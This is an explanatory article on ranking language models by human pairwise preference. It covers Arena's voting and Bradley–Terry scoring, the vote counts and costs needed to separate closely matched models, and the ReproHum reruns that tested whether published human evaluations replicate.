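# Human preference evaluation of language models: cost, replicability and distance from end users

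## What a human preference evaluation is

A human preference evaluation ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking people which model's answers they prefer. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same prompt (the question or request typed into the model) and says which is better, or that they tie. This judgement is called a pairwise comparison. Given enough comparisons across enough models, a statistical procedure can rank the models. The best-known ranking is on a website named Arena, where anyone can vote.

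### Why people compare answers instead of marking them

The older way to test a model is the static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, a short program checks whether the model picked the right letter. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site of the same name, that static benchmarks remain the most common kind of test, partly because they are cheap and anyone can rerun them.

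Some requests have no answer key. If somebody asks for a letter declining a wedding invitation without giving offence, thousands of different letters would do, and nobody can list them all in advance for a program to check against. When Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced the site's launch, they explained that they turned to people because much of what users ask a chatbot is open-ended, and a program that grades the quality of the reply is very hard to write. Chiang and colleagues add that some complex tasks have no definitive right answer.

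Even tests with right answers had begun to become less reliable, because models train on much of the internet, which contains the benchmarks. Ruder's *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* describes models that could repeat test items word for word. It also reports that when researchers wrote new problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics questions, models from the Mistral and Phi families did about 10% worse on them. Prompts that visitors type in themselves are harder to prepare for. The company behind Arena, then named LMArena, said that around 70% of prompts each month were new.

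None of this explains why people should compare two answers when they could give each a mark out of ten. The trouble with marks is that one person's seven is another person's five, and Chiang and colleagues saw no way to hold a large crowd of strangers to a common standard. People are not very consistent with themselves either. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite an experiment in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when they met it again a short while later. Some studies have found either-or choices steadier than ratings, though the same wavering can creep into a choice when neither answer is clearly stronger. (Some evaluations hand the choice to a model judge, a language model that stands in for the person.)

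### One vote on Arena

An arena (lower case) is a website or app where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The largest opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research collective LMSYS. Its first leaderboard ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. In September 2024 the project moved to its own address, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the move as a graduation from the collective. The team founded a company in 2025 and took the name LMArena, then shortened it to Arena in January 2026. By then Arena had, by its own count, more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

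The site's procedure has changed less than its name. A visitor opens battle mode and types a prompt, such as the request for the wedding letter. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. If neither answer is clearly better, the visitor can continue the conversation with both models until one is. The visitor then votes by picking one of the two answers, calling a tie, or rejecting both with a button for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, draws new models for the next prompt.

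Anonymity is the main safeguard in this design, since a visitor who knew which answer came from a famous company might vote for the company. Votes cast with the names in view do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the founding paper describes a filter that removes conversations that mention a model's or a company's name. There are few other controls on the voter. Visitors write their own prompts, and the site gives them free use of the models but does not pay them for votes.

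Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the site has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it turns into battles between two randomly drawn models. Visitors in these chats may decline to vote, and the site discards those cases, so every remaining vote is for A or B. The prompts are longer and harder than in battle mode. The votes also showed two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. The site now adjusts its scores for both.

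Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. Models averaged about 8,000 votes each in the site's first nine months. Developers can also test unreleased models under codenames and see the results privately. This practice is central to the dispute that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) started.

### From votes to scores

The simplest way to rank models would be to count how often each one wins. But a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look strong. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score, chosen so that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one beats the other. On Arena's scale the formula is

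p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is model A's score minus model B's, and p is the chance that A wins. Take a lead of 100 points. Then d/400 is 0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 gives 0.64, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of decisive votes and lose the other 36%. A lead of 10 points, which can look substantial on a leaderboard, gives 51%. A lead of 50 gives 57%, and it takes 400 points to reach 91%.

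The 64% needs a small correction because visitors can also call a tie. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from that December, explains that the site counted a tie as half a win and half a loss when it adopted the formula. If a third of all votes between two models are ties, those ties supply about 17 of the leader's 64 points per hundred votes. The other 47 come from the 67 votes in which the visitor picked a side, so the leader wins about 71% of decisive votes. The usual reading is close enough for most purposes, but it understates the leader's share of decisive votes when ties are common.

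The scores have no natural zero. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the site multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, a step they call "purely cosmetic". Adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction. A score of 1,400 therefore shows only how a model fares against the others listed, not whether it is any good. A visitor who presses "both are bad" cannot lower both models' scores together.

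A program finds the scores by searching for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. The scores can then be used to compare two models that voters never saw together. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100. A therefore leads C by 200 points, which the formula converts to a 76% chance of beating C. This also allows a new model to be ranked after it has been compared with only some of the others.

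It is also a strong assumption, because people might prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its warmth, and no single score per model can reproduce that cycle. *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists further conditions, including that the comparisons form a representative sample and that a chain of match-ups connects every model to every other. LMSYS adds that the models must stay the same while people vote on them, which a company's hosted model may not do. Chiang and colleagues point out that, with a suitable calculation, the error bars around the scores hold in large samples even if the formula is only roughly right, though its prediction for any particular pair may still be wrong.

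### Three senses of repeatability

Whether such a ranking is repeatable depends on what is being repeated, and the usual terms do little to clarify this. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, found "reproducibility" and "replicability" used with incompatible meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery had swapped its definitions of the two. For preference rankings, it is enough to distinguish three things.

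One is recomputation, which means running the calculation again on the same votes. When Arena began, this could give different results, because the site used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, which adjust the scores after every game and so depend on the order of the votes. The team coped by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders. In December 2023 they moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which takes all the votes at once and ignores their order. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and favours a rival system, Glicko, when the numbers are uneven. Arena reweights the votes to allow for uneven sampling. LMArena has published its ranking code and some sets of votes. Since the company releases only a fraction of its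 data, an outsider can recompute a ranking from the public votes but cannot fully recompute the official one.

Replication requires more, because somebody has to run the evaluation again with new judges to see whether the result holds. In a small example from Arena, LMSYS noticed in late 2023 that the March version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had scored 1201 and the June version 1152. With a 49-point gap, the older version would be expected to get 57% of the votes against the newer one. But the site had retired the March version after the update, so the two had faced partly different visitors and different opponents, which might have caused the gap. The team put the March version back online and collected 1,000 new votes, and it still did well.

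On an open site a replication can never be exact, because the prompts, the visitors and the rival models all change from month to month. LMArena presents this as an advantage, and it does prevent models from memorising the test. But when a ranking shifts, the cause may be hard to find. Belz and colleagues borrow a useful idea from metrology, the science of measurement, which treats reproducibility as a matter of degree, based on how widely repeated measurements scatter when specified conditions change. For a preference evaluation, these conditions would include who judged and what they asked.

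The most demanding test is agreement across protocols, where a different kind of study reaches the same finding. Researchers might pay experts to judge, fix the prompts beforehand, or time people at a task instead of asking what they prefer. Chiang and colleagues checked agreement in this way by comparing visitors' votes with expert raters' judgements, and they report good agreement. A ranking could fail this test even if it can be recomputed exactly and replicates well with new, similar visitors. It would then reliably show what those visitors like but be a poor basis for broader claims about the models.

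### Developers, builders, users and judges

Much of the argument over these rankings is about whose preferences they record. Developers such as OpenAI and Google make the models. A builder-consumer is a person or firm that uses a model to build a product or tool, such as a software company that turns one into a booking assistant for hotels. An end user is a person who uses a model, or a product built on one, for their own purposes, such as a hotel guest who wants the booking assistant to change a reservation. The guest may not know which model the assistant runs on.

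The judges in a human preference evaluation may not be end users. In paid studies, they often read answers to prompts that somebody else wrote and have no stake in the subject. Arena's visitors are closer to real users because they bring their own prompts. A visitor who needs a wedding letter is an end user in the full sense, but Arena gives that person's vote the same weight as the vote of someone who enters a riddle to test the models. Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They are all self-selected. The company earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and the laboratories whose models it ranks.

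Critics make three complaints about evaluations of this kind. Elangovan and colleagues state two of them, that human evaluation tends to be expensive and that it is difficult to repeat. It is expensive because someone has to read two answers for every vote, a ranking needs thousands of votes for each model, and developers keep releasing new models. The difficulty in repeating it is mainly in replicating the results, since a new set of judges may rank the models in a different order.

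The remaining complaint is distance from users, which neither more money nor better statistics would fix. A preference records how much somebody liked an answer, which may have little to do with how well it served them. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which participants preferred a two-level computer menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a single-level one, and suspect the same could happen with a model that drafts emails. How much people like the drafts doesn't show how much time the drafts save them. To measure that, somebody has to build the email tool and watch people use it.

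## Statistical theory: how many judgements a comparison needs and what they cost

A preference evaluation costs more as the models in it become more alike. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 56% of the time. The preference margin, the distance of that share from one half, is 0.06. In 50 votes A should win about 28 and B about 22, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time. An evaluator needs more votes to tell the two situations apart. The number of votes needed grows as one over the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples it.

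### Where the sample size comes from

If people had no preference, A's share of n independent votes, excluding ties, would average 50%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.5/√n. A difference is significant at the 5% level only when A's share is more than 1.960 standard errors from 50%, because chance alone would take it that far in 5% of tests.

The evaluator also wants enough statistical power, the chance that the test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. For 90% power, the true share has to lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond the cut-off, so that nine results in ten clear it. The margin δ must therefore equal 3.242 standard errors:

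δ = 3.242 × 0.5 / √n

Solving for n gives

n = 3.242² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The 56% example requires 731 votes. The standard error is then 1.85 percentage points and the cut-off is 53.6%. The true share is 2.4 points above the cut-off, or about 1.28 standard errors.

| Preference margin | Share preferring the better model | Equivalent lead on Arena's scale | Decisive judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
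| 0.10 | 60% | 70 points | 263 |
| 0.06 | 56% | 42 points | 731 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 35 points | 1,050 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 7 points | 26,300 |

Too few votes can also produce exaggerated results. With 100 votes, only an observed margin of about 0.10 or more is significant. If the true margin is 0.05, the test has roughly a 17% chance of finding a significant difference, and when it does, the observed margin is at least about twice the true one. Anyone who repeats the evaluation should then expect a smaller difference.

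### How close the models are

Whether these numbers matter depends on how small the margins are in practice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applied the formula to early votes from Arena and to human judgements on MT-Bench, a curated benchmark with fixed prompts. The Arena data had 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, and the MT-Bench data had 15 pairs.

Most of the Arena pairs were easy to separate. At the median margin of 0.321, the better model won 82% of decisive votes, and about 26 votes would be enough to identify it. A quarter of the pairs had margins of 0.190 or less and would need at least 73 votes. The closest tenth had margins of 0.082 or less and would need at least 395.

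Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins within 0.10, though a percentage based on so few pairs is imprecise. Lee writes that such pairs need at least 500 judgements for 90% power, but the formula gives 263 at a margin of exactly 0.10. The figure of 500 comes from the six pairs' median margin, 0.072, for which the formula gives 506. A pair in this group therefore needs at least 263 judgements, and typically about 500.

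The top of the current leaderboard is much tighter. On 22 November 2026, Arena's first and tenth text models scored 1,527 and 1,501. That 26-point lead corresponds to a margin of 0.037, so a direct test of first against tenth would take about 1,900 decisive votes. Every other pair in the top ten would need at least as many, and all 45 pairs would fall into Lee's hard group.

Near ties remain near ties as more votes come in. Lee compared the margins of Arena pairs after their first 50 votes with their final margins and found a rank correlation of 0.93, with no drift in either direction. All the pairs that looked close early were still close after 200 votes.

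Lee found similar near ties outside chat. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of preferences between generated images, 14.2% of comparisons had margins within 0.10. In BigCodeArena, where people can run the models' code before voting, the share was 41%. These shares are less certain, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, where the standard error is 0.16. The typical budgets Lee quotes for these near ties, about 1,600 and 1,364 judgements, are roughly a quarter higher than the formula gives for 90% power and are consistent with 95% power.

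Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before committing to a full evaluation. A pilot can show that two models are far apart, but it gives a poor estimate of how many votes a close pair needs. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which leads to the estimate of 731 votes. The 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true share were 70%, 66 votes would be enough, and if it were 51%, the evaluator would need 26,300. Lee also recommends that an evaluator who finds no difference report how small a difference the test could have detected, and not conclude that the models are equal.

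### Whether better use of prompts helps

Lee's main theoretical result is that an evaluator who cannot afford more votes often cannot compensate by choosing more revealing prompts. The information in a vote is roughly proportional to the square of the margin between the models on that kind of prompt. If A's margin over B is 0.05 on code, letters and recipes alike, votes on all three are equally informative, and reallocating them cannot help.

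Lee also proves a version for the worst case, in which the models differ on whichever kind of prompt the evaluator neglects. Sampling each kind in proportion to its share of all prompts is then optimal up to a constant factor.

If the difference between two models is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, the evaluator can collect a few votes on every kind and then collect the rest where the margins look largest. Lee tested this two-stage scheme by redrawing votes from existing records. On Arena, where Lee had to group the prompts into broad types such as language, the scheme did not improve detection on average and sometimes made it worse. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still far below 90%. The largest gain for any pair was 17.5 percentage points.

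Lee is more hopeful about curated prompts, concluding that curation removes noise and produces larger margins. For pairs of models that appear in both Arena and MT-Bench, the median variance in preferences from prompt to prompt was about 1.5 times as high on Arena (0.102 against 0.066).

This comparison probably overstates the benefit. Almost every Arena prompt received only one vote for a given pair, so the win rate on a prompt was either 0 or 1, and disagreement between voters was counted as variation between prompts. MT-Bench collected several judgements per prompt, so Lee could separate out a further 0.015 of variance within prompts. Adding that back gives a total of 0.081 and lowers the ratio to about 1.3.

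In Lee's summary, the median margin is also no larger on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321), although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. In another comparison, which included Arena pairs with fewer votes, MT-Bench separated models more clearly at the same budget. It seems plausible that curated prompts help, but these data do not show by how much. With one vote per prompt, the variance of a vote in a close contest is near 0.25 whatever the prompts are, so curation saves votes only if it widens the margin. Widening it from 0.05 to 0.06 would cut the number of votes required from 1,050 to 731.

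### A two-point lead

Two Anthropic models led Arena's text ranking in the first week of September 2026. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the technology news site IT之家, reproduced the table. Claude Fable 5 had 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its high setting, had 1505 ± 4 points from 72,099 votes.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2-point lead gives a win rate of 50.29%, and a direct test with 90% power would need about 317,000 decisive votes to detect it. Small changes in the scores greatly change this number. An undated version of Arena's own page lists the two models at 1506 and 1505, and a 1-point lead would require almost 1.3 million decisive votes.

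Ties reduce the number of votes needed somewhat, if Arena still counts each as half a win. If a fifth of the votes are ties, close to the 21% that Lee found for near ties, the margin among decisive votes rises to 0.0036. The test then needs about 203,000 decisive votes, or 254,000 including ties. That is still several times what either model had received.

Arena pools each model's votes against all its opponents instead of running direct tests of this kind. A vote between Claude Fable 5 and a third model therefore counts towards every comparison that involves Claude Fable 5, including the one with Claude Opus 4.6. But it provides less information about the gap between those two than a direct vote would, because comparing them through third models requires estimating two scores, each with its own error. Even if Arena knew the opponents' scores exactly and all the opponents were about as strong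 as the two leaders, it would need twice as many votes for each leader as the whole direct test requires, or four times as many in total. For the 2-point lead, that is about 1.3 million votes.

The published error ranges give a higher figure. If they are 95% intervals and the two errors are independent, the lead is 2 ± 6.4 points, so the second model could easily be the better one. For 90% power, the combined error would have to be 5.3 times smaller. Since error falls with the square root of the number of votes, that takes 28 times as many, or about 2.8 million votes involving one of the two models. By late November, Arena had collected 9.2 million text votes across all 427 models. A direct test would also avoid the assumption that one score per model is enough.

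All these counts assume that the votes are independent. If every pair of votes had a small correlation ρ, even an unlimited number of them would provide no more information than 1/ρ independent votes. A direct test of the 2-point lead would therefore require ρ to be below about three in a million. Lee found almost no effect from correlation between votes on the same prompt, as expected when prompts hardly ever repeat. That check does not cover correlation that arises because one person votes many times or because the site attracts an unusual crowd one month.

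### What the judgements cost

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the cost of judgements from ordinary paid participants. Its study, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States through the company Prolific. Participants chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, then rated the models on four qualities and picked an overall winner. They earned £9 an hour, and the median session took about 15 minutes.

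A session therefore cost about £2.25 in pay, if the average length was close to the median. About 10% of the overall judgements were ties, so each decisive judgement cost about £2.50. This figure assumes one overall judgement per session and the same share of ties at every margin. It leaves out Prolific's fees, the cost of running the models and the researchers' time. It is also somewhat low for close pairs, because people call more ties when the answers are similar. At Lee's tie rate of 21%, a decisive judgement would cost £2.85.

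Specialists are much more expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI evaluation built on tasks from 44 occupations. People from the relevant occupation compared models' work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The average comparison took over an hour. An expert's first grading of a given task took 109 minutes on average, which the team priced at $86 using median wages for each occupation. They add that such experienced people would probably charge more.

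The table below applies these two prices to the formula. The specialist column assumes that every comparison takes 109 minutes, that comparing two models takes as long as comparing a model with a person, and that there are no ties. It excludes the cost of writing the tasks.

| Preference margin | Decisive judgements | Ordinary participants, at £2.50 | Specialists, at $86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 263 | £660 | $23,000 |
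| 0.06 | 731 | £1,800 | $63,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,050 | £2,600 | $90,000 |
| 0.01 | 26,300 | £66,000 | $2.3 million |

At these prices, a single direct test of September's 2-point lead would cost about £790,000 with ordinary participants and $27 million with specialists, and it would compare only one pair of models.

Cost depends as much on the length of the session as on the wage. If a participant read two short answers and voted in two minutes (an assumption, not a figure from HUMAINE), the same hourly pay would come to 30p per session, and every cost in the left-hand column would fall by a factor of seven and a half. However, the evaluator would then get a first impression of one reply instead of a judgement on a conversation. Specialist work is harder to shorten, because an expert needs time to check a long spreadsheet.

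OpenAI's design shows roughly what a specialist evaluation costs. For each of 220 tasks, the team took three outputs from each model and had three experts grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 each, that is about $170,000 per model. If each comparison took an hour, the same wages would give about $94,000. The actual cost may have been lower, since experts sometimes ranked several deliverables in one sitting and would have had to read the brief only once.

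Those 1,980 comparisons also provide less information than 1,980 independent ones would, because each task has nine of them. If they were independent, the evaluation could reliably detect a margin of 0.036. If all nine judgements on a task always agreed, the evaluation would contain only 220 independent results, and the smallest detectable margin would be about 0.11. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, so the actual smallest detectable margin is between these two values. Beyond a certain point, the team would learn more from new tasks than from more judgements on the existing ones, but someone has to write the new tasks, and each existing task takes a professional about seven hours to complete. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is expensive and offer a model judge as a cheaper but imperfect substitute.

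### Adaptive pairing

An evaluator comparing many models can collect fewer judgements by avoiding lopsided match-ups. If A has won 45 of its first 50 votes against B, further votes between them add little information. HUMAINE used the TrueSkill rating system to choose the match-ups with the least certain outcomes. This avoids unnecessary votes on pairs that are already settled, though it doesn't reduce the number needed for a close pair.

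*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) simulated giving higher-ranked models more judgements, using human scores from 37 machine translation evaluations with an average of 15 models each. Judges in these evaluations score one translation at a time, so the results carry over only loosely to pairwise votes. Every model first received scores on five items. After that, a model's chance of being judged next was proportional to one over its current rank, so the leader was ten times as likely to be chosen as the model in tenth place. The team compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full data, using a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged across budgets, equal allocation scored 0.924 and the rank-based scheme scored 0.951.

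This improvement comes with a less precise ranking of the weaker models, where a builder with a small budget may be looking for a cheap one. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that judges may change their standards as weak models drop out, because a translation that looked good among poor ones may look ordinary among excellent ones.

The order of the items can also bias the comparison. If judges see the easy items first, a model that drops out early is scored only on easy items and looks better than it is. With that ordering and simple averages, the rank-based scheme scored 0.849, compared with 0.873 for equal attention. Correcting for each item's estimated difficulty raised the rank-based scheme's score to 0.903.

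Adaptive pairing can also change what a ranking measures. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines the target as a fixed population of prompts and preferences in which every pair of models has equal weight, but an adaptive scheme collects far more votes on some pairs than on others. Because a single score per model does not describe preferences perfectly, the fitted scores depend partly on how often the site chose to compare each pair, and the analysis has to correct for this.

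### Choosing prompts on which models differ

Another way to save judgements is to skip prompts on which the two answers are nearly the same. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ranked prompts by how far apart two models' answers were, using the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. Human judges recorded up to 54% fewer ties on the top 20% of prompts than on a random sample. The models were small by current standards, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and some struggled to produce sensible answers. The method also needs each model's probabilities, which an outside evaluator may not be able to obtain.

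Cutting ties by 54% reduces the number of judgements needed by much less than 54%. If a fifth of judgements are ties, the cut raises the number of decisive judgements per hundred from 80 to about 91, so the evaluator needs about 12% fewer judgements to reach the same decisive total. A larger reduction would require the selected prompts to widen the margin as well, which fewer ties do not guarantee, because two very different answers may still divide the judges evenly.

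Selected prompts are also less realistic. If two models write almost the same wedding letter and differ only on logic puzzles, an evaluation made up of puzzles will reveal the difference quickly, but someone who mostly needs letters would notice no difference. To estimate how often users would prefer one model, the evaluator has to know how common each kind of prompt is in real use and weight the results accordingly. The average then includes the near-identical letters again, which makes the overall margin small.

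## Repeat experiments: what happened when human evaluations were run again

Only a replication can test whether a new group of judges would share the first group's preferences. A sample-size formula shows just how often chance alone would overturn a result. The most direct evidence from replications comes from ReproHum, a project that brought together about twenty institutions to repeat published human evaluations in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to summarise, translate and write text. Many of the repeats appeared in ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks in which laboratories repeat an experiment and compare their results with the original.

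### The search for studies to repeat

The team first needed experiments that outsiders could repeat. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of one leading conference and one leading journal from 2018 to 2022, which found 177 papers that mentioned both "human evaluation" and "participants". The team set aside 61 of them, including papers that only discussed human evaluation, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and studies that would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments to judges. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for a repeat. For 59 of the 116, the team could not tell how many people had taken part.

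The team then wrote to the authors. For 71 papers, nobody replied, even after reminders. Many of those who replied could not help, most often because a student had left and the files were gone. After several rounds of questions, the team had full details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. That figure covers only fairly cheap studies with ordinary judges, so it would have excluded an evaluation like OpenAI's GDPval, which uses specialist graders.

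The team chose six experiments and, while preparing the reruns, found flaws in five. Some published figures made systems look better or worse than they were. One procedure failed to shuffle the items as it should have, and one analysis relied on a favoured judge instead of an average. Reiter, a co-author, reports in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* that a partner laboratory later found a flaw in the sixth experiment too. All six came from researchers who were willing to answer questions, and Reiter thinks it plausible that they cared more about their work than those who did not reply. If so, the experiments that nobody could examine are unlikely to have fewer flaws.

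An exact rerun would repeat the flaws, but a corrected one would no longer be the same experiment. The team decided to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two laboratories run it. They would measure reproducibility between the two new studies, not against the original. But the 2024 and 2025 ReproNLP overviews also compare the reruns with the originals.

### How the laboratories matched the originals

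The 2025 round consisted of eight reruns of six experiments. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* that each laboratory reassessed one quality, such as readability, on one dataset. The laboratories used materials supplied by the original authors, but could not contact them directly or discuss the work with other laboratories. They all followed the same rules on pay and reporting. The reruns used the same number of judges as the original experiments in the five cases where that number is known.

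In an earlier batch, published in 2023, the team had tried to establish every detail of the original experiments, but gave this up as "ultimately infeasible". However many questions the authors answered, others remained, such as what instructions the judges had received. The team also reasoned that a sound result should hold despite small changes in procedure. From then on, when a detail was missing, the laboratories drafted a solution, the project team reviewed it, and both laboratories assigned to the experiment used the agreed version.

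Some of the remaining differences were larger. In *ReproHum*, Arvan and Parde (2025) list the differences between their rerun of an experiment on reworded questions and the original. They recruited judges through Prolific instead of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, admitted Australians and Canadians as well as Britons and Americans, and asked only about meaning, whereas the original judges had also assessed fluency and wording. When a rerun like this fails to reproduce the original result, the cause may be unstable preferences or the changed conditions, and one rerun is not enough to tell which.

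### CV*, a measure of how far results scatter

To put a number on the gap between an original and its reruns, the project uses a measure called CV*. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, adapted it from metrology. It starts from the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a set of results divided by their mean. The asterisk marks two corrections for small samples:

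CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of their scores, and s* is the standard deviation corrected for bias.

One of the six experiments concerned a system by Yao and colleagues that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Judges rated readability from 1 to 5. The system averaged 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the 2025 rerun. Subtracting 1 makes the scale start at zero, so the scores become 3.71 and 2.85. The calculation then runs as follows:

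1. The mean is 3.28.
2. The ordinary sample standard deviation is 0.86/√2, or 0.608.
3. With only two values, that figure is too low on average. Dividing it by 0.798 corrects for this and gives 0.762.
4. Dividing by the mean gives 0.2324.
5. The second correction multiplies this by 1 + 1/8, or 1.125, which gives 0.2614. CV* is therefore 26.14.

Shifting the scale to start at zero changes the result because CV* divides by the mean. On the original 1–5 scale, the same two ratings would give a CV* of about 20. With two studies the corrections almost cancel, so CV* is very nearly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their average. Here the difference is 0.86 and the average is 3.28, which gives 26.2%.

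The team calls a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. These bands come from experience with earlier reruns, and there is no theoretical basis for treating a 10% gap as harmless. *RecourseBench* (2026) applies the measure outside language research, to methods that tell people how to get a different decision from an automated system.

CV* does not measure whether a rerun puts the systems in the same order, which is what a leaderboard reports. The team therefore also counts how many pairwise ranks (which of two systems scored higher) a rerun keeps. The readability rerun kept all three. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) includes an earlier rerun of the same test, which also kept all three. Its judges gave Yao's system 4.52, for a CV* of only 5.24. The two reruns' scores for that system differed by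 0.67 points, but both reruns put the systems in the same order.

| What the judges assessed in 2025 | Judges per rerun | Mean CV* | Pairwise ranks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning of reworded questions (two reruns) | 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning of sentences made more positive | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
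| Overall quality of summaries (two reruns) | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

### Rankings that held

The closest match between an original and its rerun was for an experiment by Bai and colleagues on systems that summarise a text in another language. Seven judges picked the best and the worst of four summaries. A system's score was the share of times its summary was picked as best minus the share of times it was picked as worst. The rerun ranked all six pairs of systems in the same order as the original, and no human evaluation in ReproNLP has had a lower CV*.

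The format accounts for part of that. Every judgement adds one point to one system and takes one from another, so the four scores always sum to zero. Stricter judges can lower all the scores on a rating scale, as happened with readability, but they cannot do so here. The format does not fix the order of the systems, however, so the six matching ranks are better evidence than the low CV*.

Hosking and Lapata's experiment on reworded questions is closer to an arena vote, because judges saw two versions of a question and chose the one nearer in meaning to the original. The experiment compared four systems on 200 questions, with three judges for each comparison, or 600 judgements per pair of systems. Both reruns ranked all four systems in the same order as the first run.

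In *ReproHum #0744-02*, the report on one of these reruns, Steen and Markert (2025) warn that the task was unusually easy. The winning system had copied the question exactly in 46% of cases, and a copy can hardly be judged worse at preserving meaning. The weakest system often left a placeholder in place of a word. Steen and Markert wrote a mechanical rule that picks an exact copy if there is one, otherwise avoids the placeholder, and otherwise chooses at random. Its results came close to the human scores, although it reversed the order of the two middle-ranked systems.

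In that rerun, five of the six pairs had preference margins of at least 0.15. Detecting a margin of 0.15 with 90% power takes about 115 judgements, so 600 were ample. The remaining pair had a margin of 0.032, which would take about 2,600 judgements to detect with the same power. Steen and Markert found no significant difference between those two systems, but Arvan and Parde found one with the same number of judgements. The original paper had claimed a difference, and although both reruns kept the order, their conflicting results leave that claim in doubt.

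### Rankings that changed

August and colleagues tested three systems that write definitions of scientific terms. Two judges, who could look things up online, marked whether each definition contained an error. When a definition counted as wrong only if both judges found an error, the systems had error rates of 16%, 33% and 67%. In the rerun the rates were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system that originally had the lowest rate now had the highest. Counting a definition as wrong if either judge found an error gave all three systems a rate of exactly 78% in the rerun, a result that one unusual judge can produce when there are only two.

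In the experiment by Reif and colleagues, six judges rated from 0 to 100 how much of the meaning remained in sentences that various systems had rewritten to sound more positive. The system that scored highest in the original experiment, at about 90, came last in the rerun, at about 46. The average across all systems fell from 84 to 63.

Only 6 of the 15 pairwise rankings held in the repeat. Four of the nine that failed were between systems that had been within 1.5 points of each other in the original, where a change of order is unsurprising. The other five all involved the top system, whose collapse is harder to dismiss.

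In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) offer two explanations for the lower scores in their repeat. The first is that the original judges were professionals who had practised on ten examples and asked questions about the instructions, while the Prolific judges had no such session. The practice may have mattered a good deal, because it is not obvious what it means to preserve the meaning of a gloomy sentence while making it cheerful. The new judges agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. The second explanation is that people expected more of AI by the time of the repeat than they had in 2021. The repeat cannot show which explanation is right, or whether either accounts for the fall of the top system.

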